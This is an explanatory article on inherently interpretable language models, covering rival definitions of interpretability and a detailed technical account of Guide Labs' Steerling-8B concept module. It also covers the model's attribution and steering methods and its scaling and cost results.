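For the third premise, if the user can reason only with straight lines, the function must satisfy

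f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every shift δ. With f(c) = 3c, c = 2 and δ = 1, the right side is ½(9 + 3) = 6, which equals f(2). With f(c) = c², it is ½(9 + 1) = 5, but f(2) is 4, so the squared function fails.

A developer can penalise a model for breaking the rules during training, but the rules then hold only approximately and only on data like the training data. The alternative is an architecture that cannot break them. For a user who thinks in weighted sums, this approach leads to a linear concept bottleneck, a design that was already six years old. Barbiero and colleagues see a consensus on how to build in the second and third premises, but they found no method that builds in shared meanings. Current methods assume shared meanings, train for them or repair them afterwards. How to build them in efficiently at scale is still an open question.

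The method produces useful tests. When a language model wrote out its reasoning alongside its answer, the violation of the second premise was above 0.8, so the written reasoning had little to do with the model's calculation. For Steerling-8B, the violation fell below 0.1 once Barbiero and colleagues counted the 500 or so most active labelled concepts. This measurement left out the model's unlabelled units, so it does not describe the whole model. They also admit that 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect, which is in some tension with the third premise.

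Their most ambitious claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They argue that a model can satisfy the interpretability premises and still use everything in its input. Their method adds a residual, an extra path that carries information the concepts miss, and trains it so that it cannot affect the interpretable part. But when the residual is on, two inputs with identical concepts can get different outputs, which the second premise forbids. The premises hold for the interpretable part, which someone could extract, but that part performs much worse. In their small language models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times as high with concepts alone as in an ordinary model. Their own design came closest to the ordinary model, but with its residual switched off, it was about as bad as concepts alone,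 so there is still a trade-off between the interpretable part and the full model.

Some of Barbiero and colleagues' ratings of existing methods also look strange given the history of tabular models. They rate logistic regression and decision trees as failing all three premises because these methods assume that their inputs are already meaningful concepts, which they say is rarely true in practice. But that assumption is reasonable for a hospital table, and a short logistic regression would satisfy a doctor who can add up weighted scores.

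Choosing different premises produces a different theory, which Barbiero and colleagues compare to getting a different geometry by changing Euclid's postulates. They do not know whether their three premises are complete. Papers led by Barbiero set one condition in 2025 and four at the start of 2026, so the requirement is still changing even within one research group.

### Guarantees for particular questions

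Guide Labs' definition covers less of the model and is easier to apply. Madsen and colleagues begin with a question about an output, such as which concepts contributed to it, and call the answer an attribution. They write the score of a possible output y as

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. A model is inherently interpretable for this question if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

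- Nativeness: the variables in the attribution are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts what will happen if someone changes a variable. If the predicted change in the score is Δ̂ℓ_y and the observed change is Δℓ_y, then |Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the changes are of a kind that training prepared the model for.
- Interpretation: each concept's description is accurate for people. Leakage breaks this condition.
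- Coverage: the variables together account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the residual.

In the bird classifier from the start, the robin's score was 2.7 for the red breast, minus 2.4 for the black cap, minus 0.2 for the wing bar. According to the attribution, setting "black cap" to zero should raise the score by 2.4. The score rises by exactly that amount because the final step is a weighted sum, so agreement holds with ξ = 0. Coverage is complete because nothing bypasses the concepts. The interpretation condition still needs a separate test.

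The definition doesn't fix ξ or ζ, so two developers could use the same five conditions and hold their models to very different standards. It also leaves open how to measure coverage when contributions cancel. Suppose an unlabelled channel adds 0.4 to the robin's score. The concepts then contribute a net 0.1 out of a total of 0.5, or 20 per cent. If we add absolute values instead, the concepts account for 5.3 out of 5.7, or 93 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the prediction would pass only by the second measure.

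Because the guarantee applies to a particular question, a model can be inherently interpretable in one respect and opaque in another. Madsen and colleagues count a model trained to fill in masked words as inherently interpretable with respect to its input, because it has learned what to do when a word is missing. Such a model may have no named concepts. They write that their definition is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

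### The definitions applied to one model

The differences are easier to see if we change the bird classifier one feature at a time. In this table, "same answers" means inference equivariance, the 2025 condition.

| Version of the classifier | Same answers | Standard Interpretable Model | Guide Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accurate concepts, weighted sum | Passes if the user draws the same conclusions from them | Passes for a user who can add weighted scores | Passes with ξ = 0 and full coverage |
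| "Black cap" also responds to shadows | Fails where a shadow changes the answer | Fails on shared meanings | Fails on interpretation |
| A neural network combines the three concepts | Can pass, with eight cases to check | Fails for a user who needs a weighted sum | Depends on ξ |
| 1,000 accurate concepts, weighted sum | Can pass, but nobody could check every case | Fails for a human with limited time | Can pass |
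| An unlabelled channel adds to the score | Fails where the channel changes the answer | Full output fails, but the concept part can pass | Passes if the concepts' share reaches ζ |

The mislabelled concept counts as a fault under all three definitions, although under inference equivariance it does so only when it changes an answer. The definitions differ most on the last two versions, which most resemble a language model. Steerling-8B has tens of thousands of labelled concepts as well as units that nobody labelled. Under Guide Labs' definition, a model with these features can still be inherently interpretable if coverage is high enough. A strict reading of the Standard Interpretable Model's premises would rule out the full model, but Barbiero and colleagues rate Steerling favourably on the second and third premises because its final step is a weighted sum. They don't set a limit on how many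 terms a person can follow.

There is a reason to prefer each approach. An auditor who has to approve or reject single decisions may need to follow the whole calculation, and a thousand exact contributions are not much help with that. An engineer who wants to find and suppress one unwanted concept may only need to know that the change will have the predicted effect. Guide Labs' conditions suit the engineer better and do not guarantee that the auditor will understand the result.

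### Is a universal definition necessary?

The computer scientist Kevin Murphy wrote in a 2023 textbook that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. The usual argument is that what people need from an explanation depends on who they are and what they are doing. In their paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can include the user as a variable, so that its form is universal even though its results differ between users. This is a fair answer to Murphy's claim as stated, but they concede most of the reasoning behind it. Someone still has to describe the user, and a description such as "can reason only with weighted sums" greatly simplifies any real doctor or judge.

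Other researchers doubt that the field needs a general definition. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed choosing interpretability methods by whether they help solve problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Hadas Orgad and colleagues argued in 2026 that research on explanations should be judged partly by whether people can act on the results. Barbiero and colleagues share the aim but object that neither proposal specifies what kind of model a designer should build.

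Engineering practice gives some support to the view that interpretability doesn't need a universal definition. Aircraft designers could specify how particular kinds of aeroplane should handle without a theory of every flying machine. Similarly, a court could require that a lawyer be able to recalculate a risk score by hand. An equivalent specification for a language model would have to name the users, the questions they may ask, the tolerance and the coverage. Guide Labs' conditions include most of these but don't set their values, and other developers have their own lists.

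Until buyers and builders agree on such specifications, researchers mostly rely on substitutes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses three that are common for concept bottlenecks: output accuracy, concept accuracy, and whether correcting the concepts improves the outputs. These measures can be used to compare bottlenecks, but they do not show how much of a model a person can follow. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote all three papers by Barbiero and colleagues, yet still writes that the field lacks an agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. He adds that without one, nobody can test the claim that a particular flaw makes a model "uninterpretable".

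## How is interpretability built into a large language model?

Steerling-8B is a 32-layer transformer with an extra component, the concept module, between the last layer and the calculation of the logits. To train the module, Guide Labs needed concept labels on far more text than people could label by hand.

### Atlas: from documents to labels

Madsen and colleagues built Atlas, a pipeline that derives concepts from the text itself, because no existing list of concepts was suitable. Other researchers had compiled a dictionary of 40,000 frequent words, but a single word cannot represent a topic that takes several sentences to express. Lists made for particular tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology, were too narrow.

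Atlas starts with a sample of web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Software joins the sentences of each document into chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then gives each chunk 10 to 15 tags by filling in a form that depends on the type of text. For a web page, the form covers the main topic, purpose, tone and any minor topics. One chunk explains how a Pokémon game raises the chance of finding a rare "shiny" creature, and its tags include "video-games", "shiny-mechanics", "informational-guide" and "neutral". The team preferred too many tags to too few, because later steps can merge duplicates but cannot recover a missing idea.

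The second stage turns tags into concepts. An embedding model converts each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings have similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups tags with similar lists. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same cluster. Mistral scores how well the tags in each cluster belong together, and the team discards clusters that score too low. Mistral then reads 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and writes a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description. Finally, software finds concepts with nearly the same meaning and merges them over several rounds.

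| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Documents in the sample | 6.6 million |
| Chunks | 44 million |
| Tags | about 500 million |
| Different tags | about 14 million |
| Clusters | 80,000 |
| Clusters that pass the quality filter | about 63,000 |
| Concepts after merging | over 33,000 |

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 come from the clusters and describe content. The rest come from short lists the team fixed in advance: about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups, and 8 categories related to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts, technology and social science for 15 per cent each, and medicine for 8 per cent. These shares reflect the training text, so the list is most detailed where the text was plentiful, which may not be where a user most needs to check the model.

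In the third stage, the team trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. The annotator compares a numerical summary of a chunk with one for each concept and predicts which concepts are present. The team ran it on about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The training labels marked concepts as present but never as absent. A chunk about a rent dispute may lack the label "contract law" only because Mistral didn't generate that tag.

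Mistral also graded the results on a scale from 1 (the concept is absent from the chunk) to 5 (the concept is central to it). Concepts that came from the original tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks averaged 2.94. A typical training label therefore names something moderately present in the text. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 as a success, but the instructions to the judge define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Another drawback is that the same model wrote the tags, named the clusters and did the grading. Human raters gave slightly higher scores than Mistral in the first two stages, though they rated samples of only 50 chunks. In a separate study, the team tested whether people recognise the concepts behind the labels.

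### Learning what "missing" means

One way to test whether a word in a prompt mattered is to remove it and see how the output changes. But replacing the word with a string of zeros gives a transformer an input that never occurred in its training. The output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the word was unimportant.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it, but Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, software picks a rate *t* between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability *t*. The model has to predict the originals. With *t* = 0.4, two of the five words in "my landlord kept the deposit" would be masked on average. Over more than a trillion training tokens, the model learns to make sensible predictions when it has no information about some positions, so the mask token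 gives it a familiar way to represent a missing word.

To write text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks. It predicts all of them, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and runs again until the block is full. In earlier diffusion models every token could draw on every other token, so each new word changed the calculation for the whole text. Steerling-8B uses block-causal attention, in which tokens can draw on their own block and earlier blocks but not later ones. Finished blocks no longer change, so the software can store and reuse their results.

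This attention pattern mainly saves computing time. The concept module does not depend on diffusion, since Ismail and colleagues also added it to ordinary next-token models. Diffusion matters for interpretability mostly because it supplies the trained mask. Madsen and colleagues see another advantage in predicting several tokens together, because expressing a concept often takes a whole phrase.

### The concept module

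The concept module splits the final hidden state h into parts before the model multiplies it by each token's list W_y to get the logits. Two small networks, f and g, read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1:

k = σ(f(h)),  u = σ(g(h))

The function σ squeezes any number into that range. The list k has 33,732 entries, one for each label from Atlas, and these are the known concepts. The list u has 101,196 entries for unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers, written K_i for a known concept and U_j for an unknown one. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results:

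k̂ = Σ k_i K_i,  û = Σ u_j U_j

The residual is whatever these two sums miss:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The module then passes k̂ + û + ε to the output step. Since that step only multiplies and adds, every logit splits into three terms:

ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

This example uses invented numbers and a two-entry hidden state. Suppose h is (1.2, 1.4) and the list for the token "deposit" is (1, 2). The logit is 1.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 4.0. Suppose also that one known concept, "tenant-landlord legal relations" (a real label from the concept list), has activation 0.8 and embedding (1.5, 0.5), and one unknown concept has activation 0.5 and embedding (1, 1).

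| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to "deposit" |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.4) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Unknown | 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |
| Residual | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Total | (1.2, 1.4) | 4.0 |

The split is exact for any set of concepts, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If we replaced the landlord embedding with random numbers that contributed 0.3, the residual would contribute 2.2 and the total would still be 4.0. Exactness alone is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful or that the model relies on them. Judging that requires knowing how much the residual contributes and what the activations respond to.

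In the first published design, which Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, the module passed only known and unknown concepts to the output step, with no residual. With the residual included, the three parts add up to the original h, and when the finished model runs, the output step receives the same numbers as it would without the module. The team kept the residual because test models predicted text noticeably worse without it. Guide Labs's notes to its released software describe the residual as a "small correction term", but the equations don't limit its size, so training has to keep it small.

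Nobody names the unknown concepts in advance. To find out what one represents, the team multiplies its embedding by the parameters of every token and looks at which tokens it promotes most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples found this way, including concepts for British spellings, "you" in six languages, and typing errors.

Storing a separate embedding for each unknown concept would take about 414 million numbers. The team instead builds them all from a shared set of 256 directions, which takes about 27 million. This makes the model less interpretable, because the unknown part can vary in only 256 independent directions out of 4,096 and more of the hidden state is left in the residual.

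### Four training losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Steerling-8B's main training run adds four of them together with equal weights.

The language-modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens. The software calculates it after the concept module, randomly dropping the residual at a rate of 10 per cent in the main run and 30 per cent in a shorter follow-up run. A model that put everything useful into the residual would do badly whenever the residual was missing, so training pushes the model to use the concepts.

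The concept loss ties each known concept to its label from Atlas. The labels apply to whole chunks, but the module gives each token its own activations, so the loss first works out the probability that a concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 otherwise. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk is enough to bring it close to 1, so the loss can be just as low if the landlord concept activates on a nearby comma instead of on "landlord". Ismail and colleagues say that a concept without a label counts as unknown, not absent, but the published formula penalises the model for activating it. If the annotator misses a concept that is present, training therefore pushes its activation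 towards 0.

The reconstruction loss keeps the residual small. It subtracts from the hidden state what the known concepts would contribute if their activations matched the labels, and trains the unknown concepts to match the remainder. In the example, the landlord activation would be 1 if it matched its label, and it would contribute (1.5, 0.5). The target for the unknown part is therefore (1.2, 1.4) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.3, 0.9). The actual unknown part is (0.5, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80.

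Without a fourth loss, the unknown concepts could duplicate information in the known ones. The landlord concept's contribution would then shrink, since part of it would go to an unlabelled copy. The independence loss measures how much the known and unknown parts rise and fall together across many tokens, and penalises any correlation. It detects only linear relationships. If an unknown concept became active whenever a known one was unusually high or low, the two effects could cancel and the loss would not detect the relationship. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear test is appropriate because the logits are linear in the two parts. That makes sense for dividing up a logit, but it doesn't show that the two parts carry different information.

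The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the part of the module that handles unknown concepts. Only the language-modelling and concept losses can train the transformer to produce hidden states that are easier to divide.

### Using the true labels first

At the start of training, the networks that predict concepts do little better than chance, so an output step that depended on their predictions would learn from noise. Leakage is also a risk, because the language-modelling loss rewards the model for encoding any useful information in a concept's activation, whether or not that information matches the concept's label.

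The software therefore begins by replacing the predicted known part with one computed from the true labels, a technique called teacher forcing. It also replaces the unknown part with the hidden state h minus that true known part. The two substitutes add up to h, so at first the output step works with the same numbers as in an ordinary language model while the module learns alongside it. The software then substitutes less and less often, because a user's prompt comes with no labels and the finished model must use its own predictions. The rate fell to one half by the middle of the main run for known concepts and by the end for unknown concepts. During the second run, of 150 billion tokens, the team reduced the rate for known concepts to zero and stopped the substitution for unknown concepts.

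The second run also limited the concepts that could contribute to each token to the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations. The main run allowed only 16 known concepts but put no limit on unknown ones, so a full account of one logit could have had over 100,000 terms. In the second run, it has at most 160 terms plus the residual. The residual includes anything the discarded concepts would have contributed, so the split remains exact. An explanation with 160 terms is still long, and most of those terms are unknown concepts.

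### Three kinds of attribution

For each chunk of text it writes, Steerling-8B can list the prompt words that influenced the chunk, the concepts that contributed to it, and similar passages from the training data. Some of these lists come much more directly from the model's calculation than others.

Input attribution uses the mask token to measure a word's effect on a logit. Suppose the logit for "deposit" is 4.0 with "landlord" in the prompt and 2.7 with "landlord" masked. The word's effect is then 1.3. Running the model again for every word would be slow, so the team uses Integrated Gradients. It moves from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding in small steps, measures how quickly the logit is changing at each step, and adds up the changes. If only one word moves, the total is the same 1.3, apart from rounding. Usually, all the words move at once, and each word's share then depends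 on how the logit changes along the path. The model was trained on the embeddings at both ends of this path, but never on one halfway between "landlord" and a mask, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one that the model was trained on.

Concept attribution is calculated directly from the module's arithmetic. A known concept contributes k_i K_iᵀW_y to one token, and the software adds up these contributions over the chunk. If the landlord concept contributes 2.0 to "deposit", 0.6 to "lease" and −0.1 to "the", its total is 2.5. A large total does not always mean that the concept determined the model's choice of words, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the landlord concept adds 2.0 to both "deposit" and "refund", it does not favour one over the other. To explain why the model chose "deposit", a user would have to compare the concept's contributions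 to both words.

Ismail and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to the activations to find which words in the prompt activate a concept. This connects the prompt to concepts, and concepts to the output. The step from concept to output is exact, but Integrated Gradients gives an estimate of how the 32 transformer layers get from prompt to concept.

Training-data attribution is a search for similar text. The software runs the finished chunk through the model and averages the hidden states over its tokens to get 4,096 numbers. A small network converts these into the 1,024 numbers that the Atlas annotator would use for the same text, and the software looks for the closest matches among the 11 billion training chunks. The team compressed each stored chunk to 64 bytes to make the search practical, but the index still takes up about 808 gigabytes. When the team searched for 1,000 chunks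 that were already in the index, the right one appeared among the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the compression works, but it doesn't test how well the small network translates from Steerling-8B's hidden states.

A training passage that resembles the model's output did not necessarily cause it. The search might return a page of advice about rental deposits, but the training data probably has thousands of such pages, and removing that one might change nothing. The page that most influenced what the model learned about the relevant law might also use quite different words. Madsen and colleagues make no causal claim and call the method a proxy for influence. They had defined this kind of attribution as a comparison made by the model's own encoder, but the index holds another model's summaries of the training text, so the method only partly fits their definition.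 Guide Labs was less careful in its February release, which described the attribution as tracing output to the training data that "drove" it.

### Changing the output

The simplest way to control the model is to change an activation inside the module. If an operator sets the landlord concept to zero in the worked example, the known part loses its 2.0 and the logit for "deposit" falls from 4.0 to 2.0. Suppose the only alternative is a word with a logit of 3.0 that the landlord concept doesn't affect. The probability of "deposit" then falls from 73 to 27 per cent, and the operator can calculate this drop before making the change.

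The software must keep the residual at its old value while making the change. If it recomputed ε = h − k̂ − û, the residual would absorb the missing 2.0 and the logit would return to 4.0. Even a correct edit removes only one contribution. The unknown concept and the residual together still add 2.0, so the model may continue to write about deposits.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, calls this a bottleneck intervention and uses it to suppress a concept. In the example prompt, a tenant's landlord refuses to return a deposit. The model normally suggests legal action, a lawyer or mediation, and the intervention is meant to stop it from mentioning landlord-tenant law.

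To add a concept, the team uses a different method, which it calls steering. The software scales the concept's embedding K_c to length 1 to get a direction e_c, and then adds it to the hidden state at every masked position:

h ← h + γe_c

The software adds a concept with strength γ at a chosen layer of the transformer and at every later layer, before the hidden state reaches the concept module. In Nguyen's example, the unsteered model responded to a prompt beginning "Things to know before you start" with instructions for installing games on a Mac. An operator can make the model continue the same opening on other subjects by adding different concepts.

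The same value of γ affects some concepts more than others, so the software sets γ separately for each concept. It finds the token whose logit the concept's direction raises most and chooses γ so that this increase equals a fixed target. If the direction raises the logit of "lease" by 0.5 per unit of γ, more than that of any other token, and the target is 4, then γ is 8.

That calculation covers only the direct path from one addition to the output, and the layers in between are not linear. For example, a layer might subtract 1 from its input and replace negative results with zero. An input of 0.5 then gives 0. Adding 1 to that input raises the output to 0.5, and adding 2 raises it to 1.5, so doubling the strength triples the effect. A real transformer has many such steps and also passes information between positions, so the added direction can change the known part, the unknown part and the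 residual all at once. The three-term split can still describe the result exactly, but only after the model has run, so it cannot predict what steering will do.

The company's descriptions sometimes blur this difference. In the introduction to the June 2026 version of their report, Madsen and colleagues called amplifying or suppressing a concept a "closed-form edit", meaning one whose effect a formula gives directly. That is accurate for changes made inside the module but not for directions added in earlier layers. They changed the phrase to "simple edit" in the August introduction but kept the older phrase for steering in a later passage.

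The main training run never included added directions, so the team used four short phases of the second run to teach the model to respond to them. One new loss rewarded the model for activating a concept when the software added its direction. Another rewarded it for giving more probability to words that are much more frequent in chunks labeled with that concept than in the rest of the text. These phases used about 400 million individually labeled tokens, because a label for a whole chunk doesn't show where the concept should appear.

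Steering can also suppress a concept by subtracting its direction, which lowers the logits of related tokens. But a direction that raises some tokens lowers others, so subtracting its full effect makes those other tokens more likely. When the team did this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to write "problem" and "breakpoints". The software now subtracts the effect only for tokens that the concept would promote. If the publishing concept has an effect of 0.8 on "publisher" and −0.3 on "problem", a suppression strength of 5 lowers the logit for "publisher" by 4 and leaves the logit for "problem" unchanged. Subtracting the full effect would have raised the logit for "problem" by 1.5.

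Even inside the module, the effect of an edit can be predicted exactly for only one run of the network. Steerling-8B runs up to 64 times to fill a block, and each word it chooses becomes part of the input for the next run. If the edit makes the model choose "money" instead of "deposit", every later hidden state may change. The operator can predict the immediate change in a logit but has to read the finished paragraph to see how the edit changed the text.

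### What remains opaque

The concept module holds about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the transformer below it, which is as hard to interpret as any other. The module can show that the landlord concept had an activation of 0.8 and added 2.0 to a logit, but it doesn't show how the network computed that activation. The same is true of "black cap" in the bird classifier.

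How much this matters depends on the task. For a paragraph about rented housing, a list of active topics may explain a good deal. But if a user asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers 408, the layers below would already have done the arithmetic. The known concepts might include "multiplication" and "arithmetic", but they would probably be just as active if the answer were 407, so they would not show whether it was right. Most of the Atlas concepts describe what a text is about, and very few describe the steps of a calculation or an argument. The module is therefore least informative about the kind of reasoning a user might most want to check.

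## Does the method scale predictably, and what does it cost?

The concept module holds only about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Before paying for a long training run, a developer would also want to know how much worse the module makes the model at predicting text, and whether that penalty grows in larger models. Guide Labs tried to answer both questions by training many small models and extrapolating to Steerling-8B.

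### Models with and without concepts

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is its validation loss. Researchers run the model on text it has not seen, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token, average the results and change the sign. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers spend more computation on training, so they can fit a scaling law to small models and use it to forecast a large one. The amount of computation is roughly

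C ≈ 6PD

operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A budget of 10²⁰ operations could train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens, or one with 400 million parameters on 42 billion.

Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models like Steerling-8B, and versions of both with the concept module. At each of four compute budgets per family, they trained models of four to six sizes and fitted a curve to estimate the best size and its loss. When plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, a family's four best losses lie close to a straight line, whose slope is the family's scaling exponent.

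They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²². They report no version of Steerling-8B without the concept module, so the direct comparison between models with and without concepts stops at about 10²⁰ operations, less than a seven-hundredth of Steerling-8B's compute.

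### Is the cost a fixed offset?

In the technical report, loss falls faster with compute for the interpretable models than for the ordinary ones, although Madsen and colleagues write on the project page that the interpretable models follow the ordinary ones with "the same slope and a small constant gap". The exponent is −0.060 for ordinary next-token models and −0.070 for those with concepts. For diffusion models, it is −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Ten times as much compute would therefore cut the loss of an ordinary diffusion model by 11.5 per cent and that of one with concepts by 15.3 per cent. If these trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

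Madsen and colleagues do not claim that this will happen, and they give a good reason to doubt the slopes. Every model with concepts, whatever its size, has the same library of 33,732. The smallest has about 9 million ordinary parameters and 74 million in the concept module, so the module makes up 89 per cent of the total. In a model with 5 billion parameters, it makes up about 5 per cent. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly for their compute, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. Without this bias, the slope might be the same as an ordinary model's, or shallower. A sweep that gave smaller models smaller libraries could help measure the true slope.

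To forecast Steerling-8B, the team used a formula that allows the loss to level off:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A_P/P^α + A_D/D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the two fractions shrink as both grow. Fitting this formula to the small diffusion models with concepts gives a forecast of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 6.6 per cent instead of the forecast 7.4. A straight line on logarithmic axes would have given a forecast of 2.25. An error of 0.11 is small for an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute of the largest of the small models, especially since Steerling-8B was also trained on a different mix of text.

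This is good evidence that developers can forecast the loss of an interpretable model, but weak evidence of how much the concepts increase that loss. The small models are probably too small to show where the curves level off. For diffusion models without concepts, the same formula has a floor of 2.658, which would mean that no such model, however large, could reach the 2.61 forecast for Steerling-8B. For models with concepts, the 90 per cent interval for the floor runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

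The model should lose little performance by design anyway, because the residual restores the original hidden state before the output step. When the team removed the residual from test models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the models' margin over guessing.

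Ismail and colleagues reported almost no penalty in December 2025 for a design without a residual. The difference probably comes from the unknown concepts, because the 256 shared directions in the later models cannot reproduce many hidden states without a residual. In tests, a separate embedding for each unknown concept raised the concepts' share of the logits from about 0.80 to 0.90, but separate embeddings need far more parameters. The reported penalty is low partly because the team gave up some interpretability where keeping it would have made the penalty much larger.

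Madsen and colleagues expect the module to make up less than 1 per cent of the largest models, but this assumes that the concept library stays the same size. They also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of parameters, each as long as the hidden state, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. At Steerling-8B's width of 4,096, a million known concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as the whole model has now, unless the team found a more compact design.

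The scaling laws also leave out the compute needed to label the training text. The annotator has 600 million parameters, so running it over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. That is a little over 2 per cent of Steerling-8B's training compute.

### Four measures of interpretability

The more surprising claim is that interpretability itself improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues measure it in four ways:

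- Concept loss is the error in the module's predictions of which Atlas labels apply to unseen text. Lower is better.
- Concept independence loss is the degree to which the known and unknown parts of the hidden state rise and fall together. Lower is better.
- Concept contribution is the share of the logits that comes from concepts and not from the residual. Higher is better, up to 1.
- Known concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5. Mistral, the language model that also named the concepts, looks at the tokens each known concept promotes most and rates how well they match its label.

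The formula for concept contribution is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the landlord example, the known part added 2.0 to the logit for "deposit", the unknown part 1.5 and the residual 0.5. The concept contribution is (2.0 + 1.5)/4.0 = 0.875, close to Steerling-8B's average of 0.876. But the named concept supplied only half of the logit. If the known part had added 0.2 and the unknown part 3.3, the score would still have been 0.875. A high score therefore means the residual is small, but people may still be unable to name what produced the output.

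Two of the other measures are hard to interpret on their own. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, but a low loss is easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about 12 labels and the loss is averaged over all concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 12 in 33,732, would score about 0.003. Independence loss has no natural scale because it adds up squared covariances. Doubling every number in both parts would make the loss 16 times as high without making the parts more closely related.

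The team fitted each measure to the small models in two ways, first using only total compute and then using model size and data separately. Extrapolating both fits to Steerling-8B gives these forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
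| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

All four measures improved with compute, both in next-token models and in diffusion models. But compute alone explains only 49 to 75 per cent of the variance among the small models, depending on the measure and the family. Treating model size and training data as separate variables raises this to 62 to 94 per cent. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the known and unknown parts more separate, while more training data mainly improved alignment. No single way of dividing a budget between size and data is best for all four measures.

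The formula based on model size and data fitted the small models better than the one based on compute, but it did not forecast Steerling-8B better overall. For independence loss, the compute forecast was too high by about 0.6, and the size-and-data forecast was too low by about 0.9. Guide Labs wrote in August that this measure came out "better than predicted", which is true of the compute forecast. But the actual value was about two and a half times the forecast from the size-and-data formula, which the same post recommends. That formula has five adjustable numbers and the compute formula has three, so the size-and-data formula may have fitted peculiarities of the small models.

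Most of these measures should improve with scale, because larger models usually get better at whatever they are trained to do. Training directly reduces concept loss and independence loss, and it raises concept contribution by keeping the residual small. Alignment is more informative, because none of the losses in the scaling study tied a concept's embedding to particular words. Alignment improved with scale among the small models, though Steerling-8B fell slightly short of both forecasts.

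The result for concept detection also depends on the metric. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that detection "stays flat" as models grow. They used AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks concepts that are present above those that are absent. In 2026, the team used concept loss and found that detection improved with model size. Both results could be true, because concept loss also depends on whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low. Larger models may produce more accurate probabilities without getting any better at distinguishing which concepts are present.

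In a forum discussion of the Guide Labs release, one reader worried that training a model on its own interpretability measures could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. This worry is only partly justified, because the module's arithmetic means every active concept changes the logits. But a model could score well on these four measures and still have leakage.

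### How capable is the model?

On seven standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, the base version of Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent. Six open models of similar size average about 57.8 per cent, but their developers used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute on them. The table also gives averages after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of just continuing text. Those averages cover a different set of six tests, so the last two columns are not comparable with each other.

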